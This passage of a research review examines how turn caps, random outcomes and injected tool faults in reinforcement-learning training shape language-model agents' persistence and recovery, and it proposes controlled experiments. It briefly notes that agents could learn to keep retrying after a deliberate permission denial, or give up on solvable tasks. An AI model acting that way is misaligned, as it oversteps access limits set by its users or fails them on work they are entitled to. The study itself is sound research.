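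The model trained with the full cap chose the better action in fewer than half of the ordinary states, but after an inserted error it did so in 65.7% of FrozenLake states and 67.3% of programming states. Comparing identical states matters because the trained model might otherwise look better at recovery only because it reached states that were easier to recover from.

The inserted errors were not environment resistance, though. In FrozenLake, the researchers inserted a random move that took the agent further from its goal. Moves in this version of the game always have their intended effect, so the agent never faced an unreliable environment. In programming, the researchers had a smaller model damage the code. They describe both kinds of error as proxies.

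The test also says nothing about willingness to continue, because it drew an action from both models in every state. The chance of completing a task after an error has two parts:

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{error}) = P(\text{continue} \mid \text{error}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{continue, error})$$

The trained model completed FrozenLake from the error states 51.3% of the time, and the untrained model did so 38.6% of the time. If both models always continued, the whole gap would reflect skill. If both succeeded 60% of the time when they continued, continuation rates of about 86% and 64% would produce the same gap. The trained model's better next moves make skill the more likely explanation, but completion rates alone can't separate skill from persistence.

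Zhu and colleagues also tested recovery from bad tool calls on BFCL, a benchmark in which agents call software functions. They cut off 191 runs just after a mistaken call and let each model take one more action. The trained model corrected the mistake in 41.4% of cases and the untrained model in 27.2%. In one example, the trained model removed an unsupported argument instead of repeating the call.

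Rewriting a failed call makes sense when the call was malformed, but after a timeout the agent should usually repeat the call unchanged. An agent that learns from its own mistakes to rewrite failed calls might retry less when the tool is at fault. Better recovery from one kind of error is therefore not evidence of better recovery from the other.

### The useful cap differs by task

Comparing a low turn cap with a high one may give opposite answers on different benchmarks. In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained models with fixed caps from 10 to 80 turns on BFCL and on AppWorld, which simulates nine everyday apps. Performance levelled off between 30 and 60 turns on AppWorld and between 20 and 50 on BFCL. Higher caps used more compute but brought no systematic improvement.

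The table gives success rates for a seven-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs, with standard deviations.

| Cap during training | AppWorld | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 15 | 21.5% ± 2.1 | 66.9% ± 1.8 |
| Constant at 50 | 31.1% ± 3.1 | 60.4% ± 4.5 |
| Rising in steps from 15 to 50 | 37.3% ± 2.9 | 55.8% ± 3.7 |
| Adjusted to the agent's successes | 39.5% ± 2.4 | 71.6% ± 2.0 |

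Raising the cap from 15 to 50 helped on AppWorld and appeared to hurt on BFCL. The BFCL result is less certain because training was unstable at the higher cap, but a model twice the size showed the same pattern on both benchmarks. Gradually raising the cap during training, modelled on the schedule that worked for Shen and colleagues, performed worst on BFCL.

The lengths of successful episodes partly explain the difference. Halfway through training, a tenth of successes took more than 37 turns on AppWorld, compared with 24 on BFCL. A cap of 15 turns therefore cuts off more useful work on AppWorld. A study that compared caps of 30 and 60 on AppWorld might find no effect on persistence simply because the agent seldom used the extra turns.

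The method in the last row sets the next cap from the agent's recent successes. If $K_t$ is the current cap and $P_{90}$ is the length that 90% of those successes stay within, the update is roughly

$$K_{t+1} = 0.9K_t + 0.1(P_{90} + 10)$$

with a maximum of 50. This is a sensible way to train an agent but a bad way to run an experiment on persistence, because the agent's behaviour changes the treatment. Suppose that unreliable tools lengthen an agent's successful episodes so that $P_{90}$ rises from 15 turns to 30. The cap would then drift towards 40 instead of 25, and two training arms meant to differ only in their tools would differ in their caps as well.

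### Taking the step cap apart

Researchers can isolate the effect of permission by changing only the turn budget the agent is told it has. They could give one trained agent a real cap of 40 turns, state the cap as 10 in some episodes and 40 in others, and place the same obstacle at turn three. If the agent gives up more often when told it has 10 turns, the stated limit directly affects its persistence. Zhu and colleagues' prompts already include the number of turns remaining, so this test would require little new software.

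To test the effect of exposure to errors, researchers could collect all the training episodes under a cap of 40, then train one copy of the model on successes that contained a recovery from an error and another on successes that did not. Both sets should come from the same tasks and contain the same number of turns. Otherwise, the first copy would probably learn from harder tasks and longer episodes.

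Zhu and colleagues have already run nearly the right test for credit assignment. On FrozenLake, they kept the cap the same and rewarded each move according to its exact value. This substantially reduced the weakness under tight caps, which suggests that rewarding every turn for the final result contributed more to the weakness than the number of turns did. On BFCL, where no exact values exist, two algorithms that estimate each turn's contribution did about as well as ordinary GRPO.

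These tests would measure persistence only if the agent could choose to stop and the software recorded when it did. The first obstacle should also come early enough to fall within every training cap. An agent capped at 5 turns in training has never practised at turn 20, so if it fails to recover there, the cause may be unfamiliarity with long histories rather than a habit of quitting. Raising the cap only gives obstacles more time to occur, so researchers who want to control whether they occur have to put them in the environment, as in training with injected faults.

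## What does randomness in outcomes teach an agent?

An agent trained where sensible actions often fail by chance should learn to retry more. If working tools often fail, a few failures are weak evidence that a tool is broken, so it makes sense to try again. An agent that retries more after noisy training may therefore have learned only how unreliable its tools are, rather than become stubborn. No published experiment appears to have trained language-model agents at several levels of randomness and then tested how long they continue on tasks that cannot succeed.

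### Transitions, observations and rewards

Suppose an agent asks a shop's software to reserve ten chairs. If transitions are random, the software sometimes fails to reserve them. If observations are random, it reserves the chairs but sometimes reports an error. If rewards are random, it reserves the chairs and reports this correctly, but the training program sometimes marks the finished task as a failure. Retrying can fix a failed reservation, but if the error report was false, the agent ends up with twenty chairs. Retrying can't affect a random reward, because grading happens after the episode ends.

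With $s_t$ for the true state of the environment and $\tilde R$ for the reward that training actually uses, the three kinds of randomness enter in different places:

$$s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad o_{t+1} \sim O(\cdot \mid s_{t+1}), \qquad \tilde R \sim F(\cdot \mid R)$$

*STORI* (Barsainyan, Lim and Liu, 2025), a benchmark of modified Atari games, divides random transitions further. The environment may replace the agent's chosen action with another, produce chance events unrelated to the action, or change its rules over time. An agent should respond differently to each. For example, repeating an action makes sense if the environment replaced it, but not if the rules have changed.

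Random errors in observations can also alter behaviour without any training. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) studied a language model that tried to open a mechanical puzzle by moving its joints. The model often repeated the same sequence of moves. These loops became about 26% less common as the chance of misreporting the puzzle's state rose to around 40%, then more common again above that level. So if two training arms also differ in observation noise at test time, a gap in repetition may come from the noise rather than from what the agents learned.

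### How chance enters the update

For a group of $G$ attempts, the basic policy-gradient update is

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i S_i$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage of attempt $i$ and $S_i$ is the direction in which to change the model's weights to make that attempt's own tokens more likely. Random transitions and observations affect both terms, because they change what the agent responds to as well as whether it succeeds. Random rewards affect only $A_i$. An agent trained with random rewards and reliable tools therefore gets no practice at handling failed calls.

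Some of the advantage is luck. An attempt may beat the others in its group because it met fewer faults, not because the agent acted better. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, splits the variance of the reward on a given task into a part explained by the environment's random draws and a remainder, and calls the first part's share the luck share:

$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{env}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{env}} + \sigma^2_{\text{pol}}}$$

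In a simulated back office where a quarter of eligible tool calls encountered a fault, the luck share was 33–38% before training and 44–53% after it. This kind of luck adds noise to the update but doesn't bias it if the algorithm only subtracts the average reward of the other attempts. Also dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, can introduce bias.

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of random yes-or-no events, and scored each group of predictions against one random outcome. In a simulation, ordinary GRPO pushed predictions to the extremes of 1% and 99%, while removing its division by the group's standard deviation made them accurate. An agent that learns to estimate whether a tool is broken might become overconfident in the same way, although these models were rewarded for their predictions and not for completing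 tasks.

Random rewards mostly slow learning down. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that under GRPO the expected gap in advantage between good and bad attempts is $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward and

$$J = 1 - P(\text{good attempt marked bad}) - P(\text{bad attempt marked good})$$

In their analysis, training reaches the same end point for any positive $J$, and a negative $J$ reverses the learning. In their experiments on programming tasks, learning changed direction at the predicted boundary.

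Sakib's training runs suggest that random rewards and random tool faults teach different things. A two-billion-parameter agent trained on clean tasks succeeded in 89.9% of tests with reliable tools. Agents trained with a grader that randomly rejected 10% of correct results did almost as well, at 88.0% or 89.4% depending on how the software assigned the random draws. When the tests included tool faults, the clean-trained agent's success rate fell to 56.4%, compared with 61.8% or 66.8% for agents trained with faults. Agents trained with random grading also did worse on these tests than agents trained with faults. Each condition had only two or three runs, so the exact gaps are uncertain, and success rates don't show whether the agents retried more or chose better remedies.

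### Matching success rates across noise levels

More randomness usually means fewer successes, which changes how much an agent can learn. *Where Groups Split* (2026) gives the chance that a group contains both successes and failures, and so provides a training signal, as

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

where $p$ is the success rate. With groups of eight, 99% of groups are informative at a success rate of 50%, but only 34% at a rate of 5%. If an agent trained with very noisy tools persists less, it may just have had a third as many useful groups.

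An experimenter can offset the noise by making the rest of the task shorter. In the invented example below, every episode has a cap of four turns, and the agent reaches one unreliable call only after making some routine calls that never fail.

| Chance that the call fails | Routine calls | Attempts available | Success if the agent always retries | Success if it stops at the first failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
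| 6.25% | 3 | 1 | 93.75% | 93.75% |
| 25% | 2 | 2 | 93.75% | 75% |
| 50% | 0 | 4 | 93.75% | 50% |

An agent that always retries has the same success rate in every row, but an agent that never retries does not. Matching can't remove this difference, because noise makes retrying more valuable. The experimenter therefore has to choose which agent's success rate to match. The untrained model is the natural choice, since both arms then start with equally informative groups. The arms' success rates will diverge as the agents learn, but continually adjusting the difficulty to prevent this would have the same flaw as a step cap that adapts to the agent. It is better to keep the tasks fixed and record how many informative groups each arm received.

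Another option is to keep the tools reliable in one arm and randomly withhold rewards there until that arm's average reward matches the noisy arm's. This separates the effect of rare reward from the effect of meeting failures. But it also penalises good behaviour at random, so it is not a neutral control. When a grader rejects 10% of correct results, 57% of groups in which all eight attempts succeeded will receive mixed rewards. Sakib calculates that in a group with one such rejection, the rejected attempt gets an advantage of −2.47 and the other seven get +0.35 each.

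Experimenters should also assign random draws the same way in every arm. Sakib compared drawing faults separately for each attempt with using the same underlying draws for all eight attempts in a group. Sharing the draws makes the comparison between attempts fairer, but 52–54% of groups then had identical rewards, against about 13% with separate draws. Two arms with the same fault rate and success rate could therefore still differ fourfold in the share of groups with identical rewards, from which the agent learns nothing.

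### How long is it rational to retry?

Suppose a tool is permanently broken with probability $q$, and a working tool fails on any call with probability $f$, independently of earlier calls. A broken tool always produces $n$ failures in a row, and a working one does so with probability $f^n$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the tool is broken after $n$ failures is

$$P(\text{broken} \mid n) = \frac{q}{q + (1-q)f^n}$$

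The next call succeeds only if the tool isn't broken and the call doesn't fail by chance, so its probability of success is $(1 - P(\text{broken} \mid n))(1-f)$. The table shows both probabilities when one tool in ten is broken.

| Failures so far | Broken, if $f = 0.1$ | Next call works, if $f = 0.1$ | Broken, if $f = 0.5$ | Next call works, if $f = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 43% | 18% | 41% |
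| 2 | 92% | 7% | 31% | 35% |
| 3 | 99% | 1% | 47% | 26% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 64% | 18% |
| 5 | >99.9% | <0.1% | 78% | 11% |
| 6 | >99.9% | <0.1% | 88% | 6% |

Whether to retry also depends on the penalty for each call. If the penalty is a tenth of the value of success, the agent should keep calling while the next call has more than a 10% chance of success, which means stopping after two failures when $f = 0.1$ and after six when $f = 0.5$. Looking one call ahead is enough here because the chance of success falls with every failure. If the agent has one call left and a second tool that works whenever the first is broken, it should switch once the first tool is more likely to be broken than to work on the next call. This takes one failure when $f = 0.1$ and three when $f = 0.5$.

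An agent trained with $f = 0.5$ could make three times as many calls to a dead tool as one trained with $f = 0.1$, even if both have the same goal and draw correct inferences from their training. If the test environment is more reliable than the training environment, the extra calls reflect a mistake about how reliable the tools are, not a stronger drive to finish.

Two features of the training setup could make an agent retry without limit. If no tool is ever broken in training, then $q = 0$ and no number of failures should convince the agent that a tool is broken. And if the reward depends only on the outcome, with no penalty for calls, the agent gains nothing by giving up while it has turns left. An experiment on when agents stop has to include broken tools and make stopping worthwhile, for example with a small penalty per call or a reward for correctly reporting that a task is impossible.

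### Learning when to switch

The closest published experiment to a test of randomness and persistence uses this same formula. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on nine million text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a key opens a locked chest 80% of the time. Sometimes the lock has changed, so the key never works but another tool, such as a hammer, does. After a failure, the player sees only "nothing", so it can't tell bad luck from a changed lock.

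The example games came from a scripted player that switched tools with exactly the probability that the lock had changed. The models copied this behavior closely. The researchers then trained them further by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for leaving the room in time.

| Chance that the rule has changed | Failures so far | Chose the key again, before reinforcement learning | Chose the key again, after it |
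|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 78% | 90% |
| 5% | 2 | 44% | 23% |
| 30% | 1 | 33% | 16% |

The same training made the models retry more often after one failure where locks rarely changed, and less often where locks changed frequently. In each case they moved towards the choice more likely to earn the reward. This supports the view that agents learn whichever response earns the reward, and counts against the idea that experiencing failure makes them more persistent in general.

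But the models could learn to switch only if they sometimes tried it. They learned to switch more in 21 of 30 training runs when the example games showed a switch after two failures in one decision out of 23. At rates of one in 232 or lower, they did so in none of 90 runs, and training made switching rarer. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict the result from the number of groups expected to contain an attempt in which the model switched and won, with about 35 such groups giving even odds. Near that threshold, runs with the same setup ended in opposite ways, so researchers who use one run per noise level could easily mistake luck for an effect of noise.

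The study varied how often the rules changed but kept the rate of bad luck at 20%, so it doesn't show what models would learn from a noisier key. Every changed lock had a tool that worked, so the models never faced an impossible task. They were tiny by current standards, with at most 85 million parameters, and wrote no reasoning.

### Partial reinforcement in animals

Psychologists have long known that behaviour rewarded only some of the time often lasts longer once the rewards stop than behaviour rewarded every time. They call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect, where "extinction" means the period without rewards. *Reinforcement Contingency Learning in Children with ADHD* credits the finding to Humphreys. *Affective–associative two-process theory* (Lowe, Almér and colleagues, 2017) traces a series of experiments through the 1940s and 1950s.

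In a later experiment that Lowe and colleagues describe, Kruse and Overmier trained rats to press one lever after a clicking sound and another after a tone. Ten correct presses earned food every time after one sound, but only half the time after the other. When the food stopped, the rats kept up the half-rewarded response for longer. *Working Memory and Reinforcement Schedule Jointly Determine Reinforcement Learning in Children* reports a similar effect in children. Those who had received partial rewards responded correctly 58.7% of the time in extinction, against 51.3% for those rewarded every time, even though the partial-reward group had done worse during training.

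*How to Improve Behavioral Parent and Teacher Training for Children with ADHD* describes one explanation, Amsel's frustration theory, which holds that missing an expected reward is frustrating, and that animals rewarded only some of the time learn to keep responding when they expect frustration. In Capaldi's sequential theory, animals instead learn that a run of unrewarded responses leads to a reward, so going unrewarded becomes a cue to continue.

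A third account treats the effect as inference. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* explains that partial rewards make extinction harder to tell apart from training. The formula for broken tools describes this if $f$ is the chance that a response went unrewarded in training. When every response earned food, $f = 0$ and one missing reward shows that something has changed. When half of them did and the prior chance of a change is 10%, a change becomes more likely than not after four missing rewards in a row.

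The effect is not universal. Lowe and colleagues report that some experiments find the reverse when the same subject experiences both schedules. *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* (Sanderson, Austen and colleagues, 2025) addressed the matching problem in mice by comparing signals that lasted 20 seconds on average and always led to food with signals that lasted 10 seconds and led to food half the time. Both kinds of signal therefore provided the same amount of food per second. Responses to both faded at similar rates once the food stopped, although studies of rats with similar controls have found the effect.

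### Where the analogy breaks down

The animal results suggest that noisy training could make agents persist, but policy-gradient training differs from animal learning. A rat notices when food doesn't arrive, whereas a language model usually never sees its reward, which goes to the training algorithm after the episode. Randomly withholding rewards therefore gives the model no experience of disappointment or of waiting for a delayed success. Random tool failures are a closer parallel to partial reinforcement, because the agent sees an error, tries again and succeeds within one episode. Training then reinforces retrying after errors. This process resembles Capaldi's account and doesn't require emotion.

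Extinction also works differently in agents than in rats. A rat keeps learning after the food stops, but developers usually test an agent with its weights fixed, so it can adapt only to what it reads during the episode. Continuing to train the agent without rewards would not reproduce extinction, because GRPO provides no learning signal when every attempt scores zero. Under such training, an agent that had always succeeded would be as resistant to extinction as one that had succeeded half the time.

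### The missing test

Existing experiments with language-model agents each lack something needed to show what randomness in outcomes teaches an agent. *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2025) trained models on FrozenLake without random movement and added it only at test time. Toh and colleagues also used random timeouts only in testing. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) trained agents in noisy tool environments, but to make them more robust. Sakib trained at a single fault rate and measured success.

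The missing experiment would train one arm with working tools that fail on 10% of calls and another with working tools that fail on 50%. In both arms, one tool in ten would be permanently broken, each call would carry the same small penalty, and the untrained model would have the same success rate. A third arm would have reliable tools but randomly withheld rewards. Each arm would need several training runs.

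All the agents would then face the same impossible tasks, in which a necessary tool never works and no other route exists. The main measure would be the chance that an agent gives up after each successive failure. If agents learn to retry from random failures, those in the 50% arm should continue longest. Those in the arm with withheld rewards should not persist unusually long, since they have never had to recover from a failed call.

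To find out whether the agents infer a tool's reliability or retry out of habit, the experimenter could begin each test with a record of twenty earlier calls to the same tool, showing either two failures or ten. An agent that infers reliability should stop retrying sooner after the better record, because failures are more surprising from a tool that usually works. If the 50% arm stops as early as the 10% arm when both see two failures in twenty, its extra retrying came from what it believed about the tools. If it still retries longer than the 10% arm whichever record they see, training has probably given it a habit of retrying that persists despite the evidence.

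## What do injected tool failures teach an agent?

Agents trained with deliberately faulty tools cope better when tools fail, but they don't clearly persist more. In the comparison that comes closest to holding reasoning length fixed, training with faults reduced the number of tool calls. This suggests that agents learn how to respond to a failure, rather than simply to keep going. However, no published study appears to have trained agents identically except for tool reliability and then compared how long they continue on impossible tasks.

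### Choosing the faults

Fault-injection software sits between the agent and its tools. It intercepts some calls and returns an error message or altered data instead of the real result.

The simplest way to set the failure rate is to give every call the same chance of failing, but then agents that make more calls encounter more faults. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) corrupted 40% of calls at random, with at most five random faults per episode and at most two in a row on the same tool. Because random faults never hit the same tool three times in a row, an agent can learn that a third consecutive failure means the tool is permanently blocked. When failures are independent, as in the earlier calculation of rational retrying, the agent can never be certain.

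An experimenter who wants equal obstacles has to control which tool fails as well as when it fails. In *Knowing When to Stop*, a 2026 study of coding agents, temporary failures always came at rounds 4 and 5, but the agent's earlier actions determined which tool failed. A model named Terra escalated the task in nine of 15 runs where the editor failed first, and in none of the 87 where the command line failed first.

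An injected fault can be visible, returning an error message, or silent, returning data that looks normal but is wrong. Visible faults differ in how much they obstruct the agent. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a timeout added about half a step to an episode, while a renamed parameter added nearly two. After a fault, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5–22.2% of trials, but made at least three identical calls in a row in fewer than 2%. Counting only identical calls as retries would therefore miss most retries.

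An experiment can set a fault's error message independently of whether the fault clears on a retry. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) taught agents to stop and report an HTTP 403 error, which means the user lacks permission. In Bench2Robust, a randomly injected 403 can disappear on the next call. An agent trained that way could learn to retry when denied permission, which is a bad lesson if the denial is deliberate.

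Agents start out poor at telling permanent errors from temporary ones. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) reports that agents did not distinguish the two in any of the reasoning traces examined. They switched tools after 57% of failures and retried after 21%, and one retried twelve times in a row.

The experimenter also decides whether the agent can work around a failure, and whether it can still complete the task at all. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) took their faults from 24,510 real error messages, but kept a faulty task only if the agent could still recover. Agents trained on such tasks never encounter a situation where they should stop.

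### Paying for an honest report

If training includes impossible tasks, the designers have to decide how much to reward an agent for honestly reporting failure. Chen and colleagues gave no reward for such reports because they feared that agents would learn to stop too early.

The fear is reasonable. Suppose a quarter of episodes are impossible, as in the last phase of their training, and the agent completes 32% of the solvable ones, as their untrained model did in one test. If completing a task and correctly reporting an impossible one each earned a reward of 1, an agent that declared every task impossible would average 0.25 per episode, and one that always tried to finish would average 0.24. Halving the reward for a correct report would reduce the first average to 0.125. The software could also withhold that reward until the agent had tried every available route.

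Research on when models should decline to answer offers two other reward schemes. *Knowing When to Quit* gives a fixed reward for abstaining, so a model gains by stopping when its chance of success falls below that reward. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents with a larger reward for refusing harder questions. If $p$ is the adjusted estimate of the agent's chance of answering correctly, a refusal earns $1-p$ before any penalty for refusing too often, so refusing is the better choice only when $p$ is below one half. Both schemes can reward an agent for giving up on a hard but solvable task. An experimenter who injected the faults knows which tasks are impossible and can reward only correct reports.

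### Fewer calls with the same amount of reasoning

*Learning to Act under Noise* presents NoisyAgent, a method for training agents on customer-service, delivery and travel tasks in unreliable conditions. A separate language model disrupts some tool results by making them fail, cutting them short, or adding misleading or redundant information. It also makes simulated users ambiguous, inconsistent or long-winded. The tasks remain solvable despite these changes.

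For each task, the agent makes some attempts in a clean environment and some in a noisy one. The algorithm then compares each attempt only with others of its kind:

$$A_i^{\text{clean}} = \frac{r_i-\mu_{\text{clean}}}{\sigma_{\text{clean}}}, \qquad A_j^{\text{noise}} = \frac{r_j-\mu_{\text{noise}}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose three of four clean attempts succeed, but only one of four noisy attempts does. With a single shared average, every success would get an advantage of +1. With separate averages, the noisy success gets +1.73 and each clean success gets +0.58, so training reinforces success under noise three times as strongly. Agent-Reflex and Bench2Robust both use a shared average. Two laboratories could therefore inject the same faults and still reinforce recovery to different degrees.

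Training starts without noise. The software tracks the gap between the agent's success rates in the two environments:

$$\Delta = P(\text{success} \mid \text{clean}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{noisy})$$

When the gap falls below 0.05, the noise becomes more severe and affects more attempts, up to half of them. This helps keep training stable. In an experiment, however, it has the same flaw as a step cap that adapts to the agent, because agents that handle faults well will encounter more of them.

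The 8-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded more often on noisy tests than one trained with the same algorithm, GSPO, in clean environments. Averaged across six domains, the gain was 3.8 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 4.7 for a 32-billion-parameter model. On clean tests, the gains were only 1.3 and 1.8 points.

The researchers also removed parts of the method and tested the smaller model on delivery tasks.

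| Training | Success with noise | Success without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.50% | 22.25% |
| Noise at a constant difficulty | 20.00% | 21.50% |
| No noise | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| No training | 11.75% | 13.75% |

Adding noise to every attempt removed most of the benefit of training. That was too much noise, so comparing only this version with clean training could wrongly suggest that noise teaches agents nothing. The schedule had a much smaller effect of 1.5 points, which could be chance.

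The most useful results for separating reasoning from resistance are the averages per episode on retail tasks.

| Tools and users at test time | Model | Tool calls | Reasoning tokens | Other output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Untrained | 13.9 | 10,897 | 2,014 |
| Noisy | Trained without noise | 13.7 | 11,012 | 2,180 |
| Noisy | Trained with noise | 11.4 | 10,964 | 4,248 |
| Clean | Untrained | 7.1 | 7,091 | 1,931 |
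| Clean | Trained without noise | 7.4 | 7,265 | 1,982 |
| Clean | Trained with noise | 6.7 | 7,534 | 3,923 |

Under noise, all three models wrote about 11,000 reasoning tokens, but the one trained with noise made the fewest tool calls. Noise added 6.3 calls per episode for the model trained without it and 4.7 for the model trained with it. If fault training mainly taught agents to keep trying, noise would be expected to add more calls for the model trained with it.

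The lengths match only in part, however. Reasoning per call rose from about 800 tokens to 960, and the rest of the output nearly doubled. That output also doubled in the clean environment, so the increase was not specifically a response to faults. The researchers also did not hold reasoning length fixed; it happened to be equal.

The agent may have made fewer calls because it cut down on pointless retries, found workarounds sooner or gave up earlier on tasks it was going to fail. Its higher success rate makes it less likely that giving up earlier explains the whole drop, but the researchers did not sort the calls into retries and workarounds, so the cause of the drop is unclear. They also didn't train a model with faulty tools and ordinary users, so some of the drop may come from handling confusing users better.

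In one example, a user asked to return a keyboard and a mouse while the tools produced intermittent errors. The untrained model gathered all the details and got the user's confirmation, but then started recommending desk lamps and never made the return. The model trained with noise returned both items. This pattern appeared in 78% of the 23 retail tasks that only the noise-trained model completed. But the comparison was with the untrained model, so ordinary reinforcement learning without noise might have fixed many of these cases.

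### Practising recovery directly

NoisyAgent leaves the agent to discover how to recover. *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead used each failed call to train recovery. After an ordinary round of GRPO, the software added an error message to a failed attempt and had the agent make several new attempts from that point. It then compared these attempts with one another, so one failure could produce a full group of training examples about recovery.

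On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, this raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 42.75% with ordinary GRPO to 46.75%. The success rate rose by an average of 5.7 points after an error and by 1.75 points without any error. Extra training alone doesn't explain the gain, because ordinary GRPO reached 41.75% when both methods had 432 updates of equal size.

Specific error messages added more accuracy than practice alone. Practice with the same generic message after every error raised accuracy by 1.25 points to 44.00%, and specific messages added another 2.75 points. A language model that could see the correct call wrote the specific messages, such as one stating which value a parameter required. Human checkers judged that 96% of the messages they sampled did not leak the answer, but the messages still showed the agent what to fix.

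On one file-handling task, the untrained model kept repeating invalid commands and the GRPO model invented a parameter. The new model searched for the missing file and then tried again, which looks more like better diagnosis than greater persistence. However, the agent's own mistakes caused the failures, so the study shows how agents learn from informative errors, not from unreliable tools.

PALADIN teaches recovery by imitation. Vuddanti and colleagues had GPT-5 simulate tools and write recoveries from injected faults, producing more than 50,000 training examples, about a fifth of which contained no fault. The training loss counts the recovery passages a second time:

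$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{all tokens}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{recovery tokens}}$$

The examples follow a table of recommended responses. After a server error, the agent should wait and retry, then stop and report if three or four attempts fail. After a 404 error, it should check the address and then try another tool. When the agent runs, the software also matches each error to one of about 55 stored examples and supplies the recommended recovery.

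The table shows the share of failures from which each model recovered.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on successful runs | PALADIN without stored examples | Full PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 32.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 37.7% | 33.5% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 51.4% | 81.2% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 49.2% | 48.6% | 79.8% |

Training on recoveries helped three of the models far more than training on successes did, but it gave Llama no extra benefit. Llama's whole advantage came from the stored examples. GPT-5 also graded the results, using guidelines that listed the expected recovery strategies. A high score therefore partly means that the agent followed the table, which sometimes requires stopping, so these recovery rates don't measure persistence.

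### When is retrying the right response?

An agent that always retries will look skilled if every fault clears. Bench2Robust addresses this by using three kinds of episode, each with the right response fixed in advance. In the first, the original tool remains usable and retrying can work. In the second, the software blocks one tool throughout, and the agent must switch to an equivalent. In the third, the software blocks every route, so the agent should stop and escalate.

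Training began with only the first kind and ended with a mixture of 30%, 45% and 25%. Chen and colleagues also wrote advice for the prompt, which listed alternative tools, past recovery rates and rules such as retrying at least once. They trained the model with this advice and tested it both with and without the advice.

| Four-billion-parameter model | No faults | Faults, standard tools | Faults, extra tools available |
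|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Untrained, with advice | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| Trained | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| Trained, with advice | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

With the standard tools, advice raised the untrained model's success rate by 16.8 points and training raised it by 6.3. A prompt could therefore fix much of the model's weakness. In one example, the untrained model transferred the customer to a human immediately after a single garbled response, although it could have looked the customer up by email.

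Among models with advice, training raised the average number of steps from 12.8 to 13.4 with the standard tools, but lowered it from 12.5 to 11.7 when extra tools were available. Success rates rose in both cases. This is consistent with the agent learning to switch sooner when it could, although the step counts come from a single evaluation run.

The reward discouraged blind repetition by halving after three identical calls and dropping to zero after four. That may be too strict, because an agent that succeeds on its third try after two timeouts loses half its reward despite doing nothing wrong.

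Bench2Robust can be used to distinguish persistence from good judgment, but Chen and colleagues scored only solvable tasks, so they did not test whether their agent stops when it should. During training, the escalation rate rose from 23.7% to 33.3% after impossible episodes appeared, which could reflect either better judgment or a larger share of impossible episodes. They also trained each model only once and did not train a control with the same advice on reliable tools.

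### The same error in a different place

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) show in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that how an agent receives an error affects how much of an obstacle it is, although all these comparisons assume it doesn't. The researchers tested 13 open models without training them, and varied where the error appeared, whether the failed call stayed in the history, and whether the agent also received a sentence of guidance.

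When a temporary error stayed in the tool's message, five of six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did. When the software removed the failed call and put the error in a note in the user's message, the same five models almost always responded correctly, even without guidance. A researcher who saw such a jump between two training arms would probably attribute it to the training.

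The way an error is delivered can also keep an agent from stopping when it should. When Llama-3.3-70B received errors that no retry could fix, it stopped correctly in 95% of cases if the error stayed in the tool's message. That fell to 2% when the failed call was removed and a note with guidance was added to the earlier user message. When the failed call was kept and the same note was put in a new user message, the model stopped in 100% of cases. With the failed call removed and the note in the earlier user message, a smaller Llama model never stopped correctly in 60 attempts, even when the note included "Do not call any tool again".

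Most other models showed little difference between those two forms, so researchers can't apply a single correction afterwards. Delivery can also affect success on whole tasks. On the ToolMaze benchmark, putting recognised errors and guidance in a new user message raised success after visible faults by 14.2 points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on another benchmark.

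In a training experiment, error messages should therefore have the same wording, position, speaker and surrounding history in every arm. If agents in one arm receive transient faults as plain tool messages, while those in another receive permanent faults through a handler that adds advice, any difference in retrying could come from the handler. Some agent software also retries failed calls automatically, so the agent may never see the obstacle. The experimenter should turn off these automatic retries, or at least record each one.

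Tool failures also need to be delivered to every arm in the same way at test time. An arm trained on reliable tools will have seen few error messages, so it may do worse simply because the format is unfamiliar. Testing every agent with a second format that none saw in training would help show whether fault training taught a general response or a reaction to particular words. Where retries could duplicate a purchase or a message, every arm should also get the same information about whether the first call took effect.

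### Persistence or better choices?

Most of these results are easier to explain if agents learned to make better choices than if they learned to persist. Fault training reduced calls in NoisyAgent, encouraged diagnosis in Fission-GRPO and taught explicit stopping rules in PALADIN. More persistence would also not solve the most common problem in *Beyond Function Calling* (2026). Agents kept using tools without recovering in 48.6% of failed runs with unreliable tools, and they stopped early or gave an invalid answer in 26.7%.

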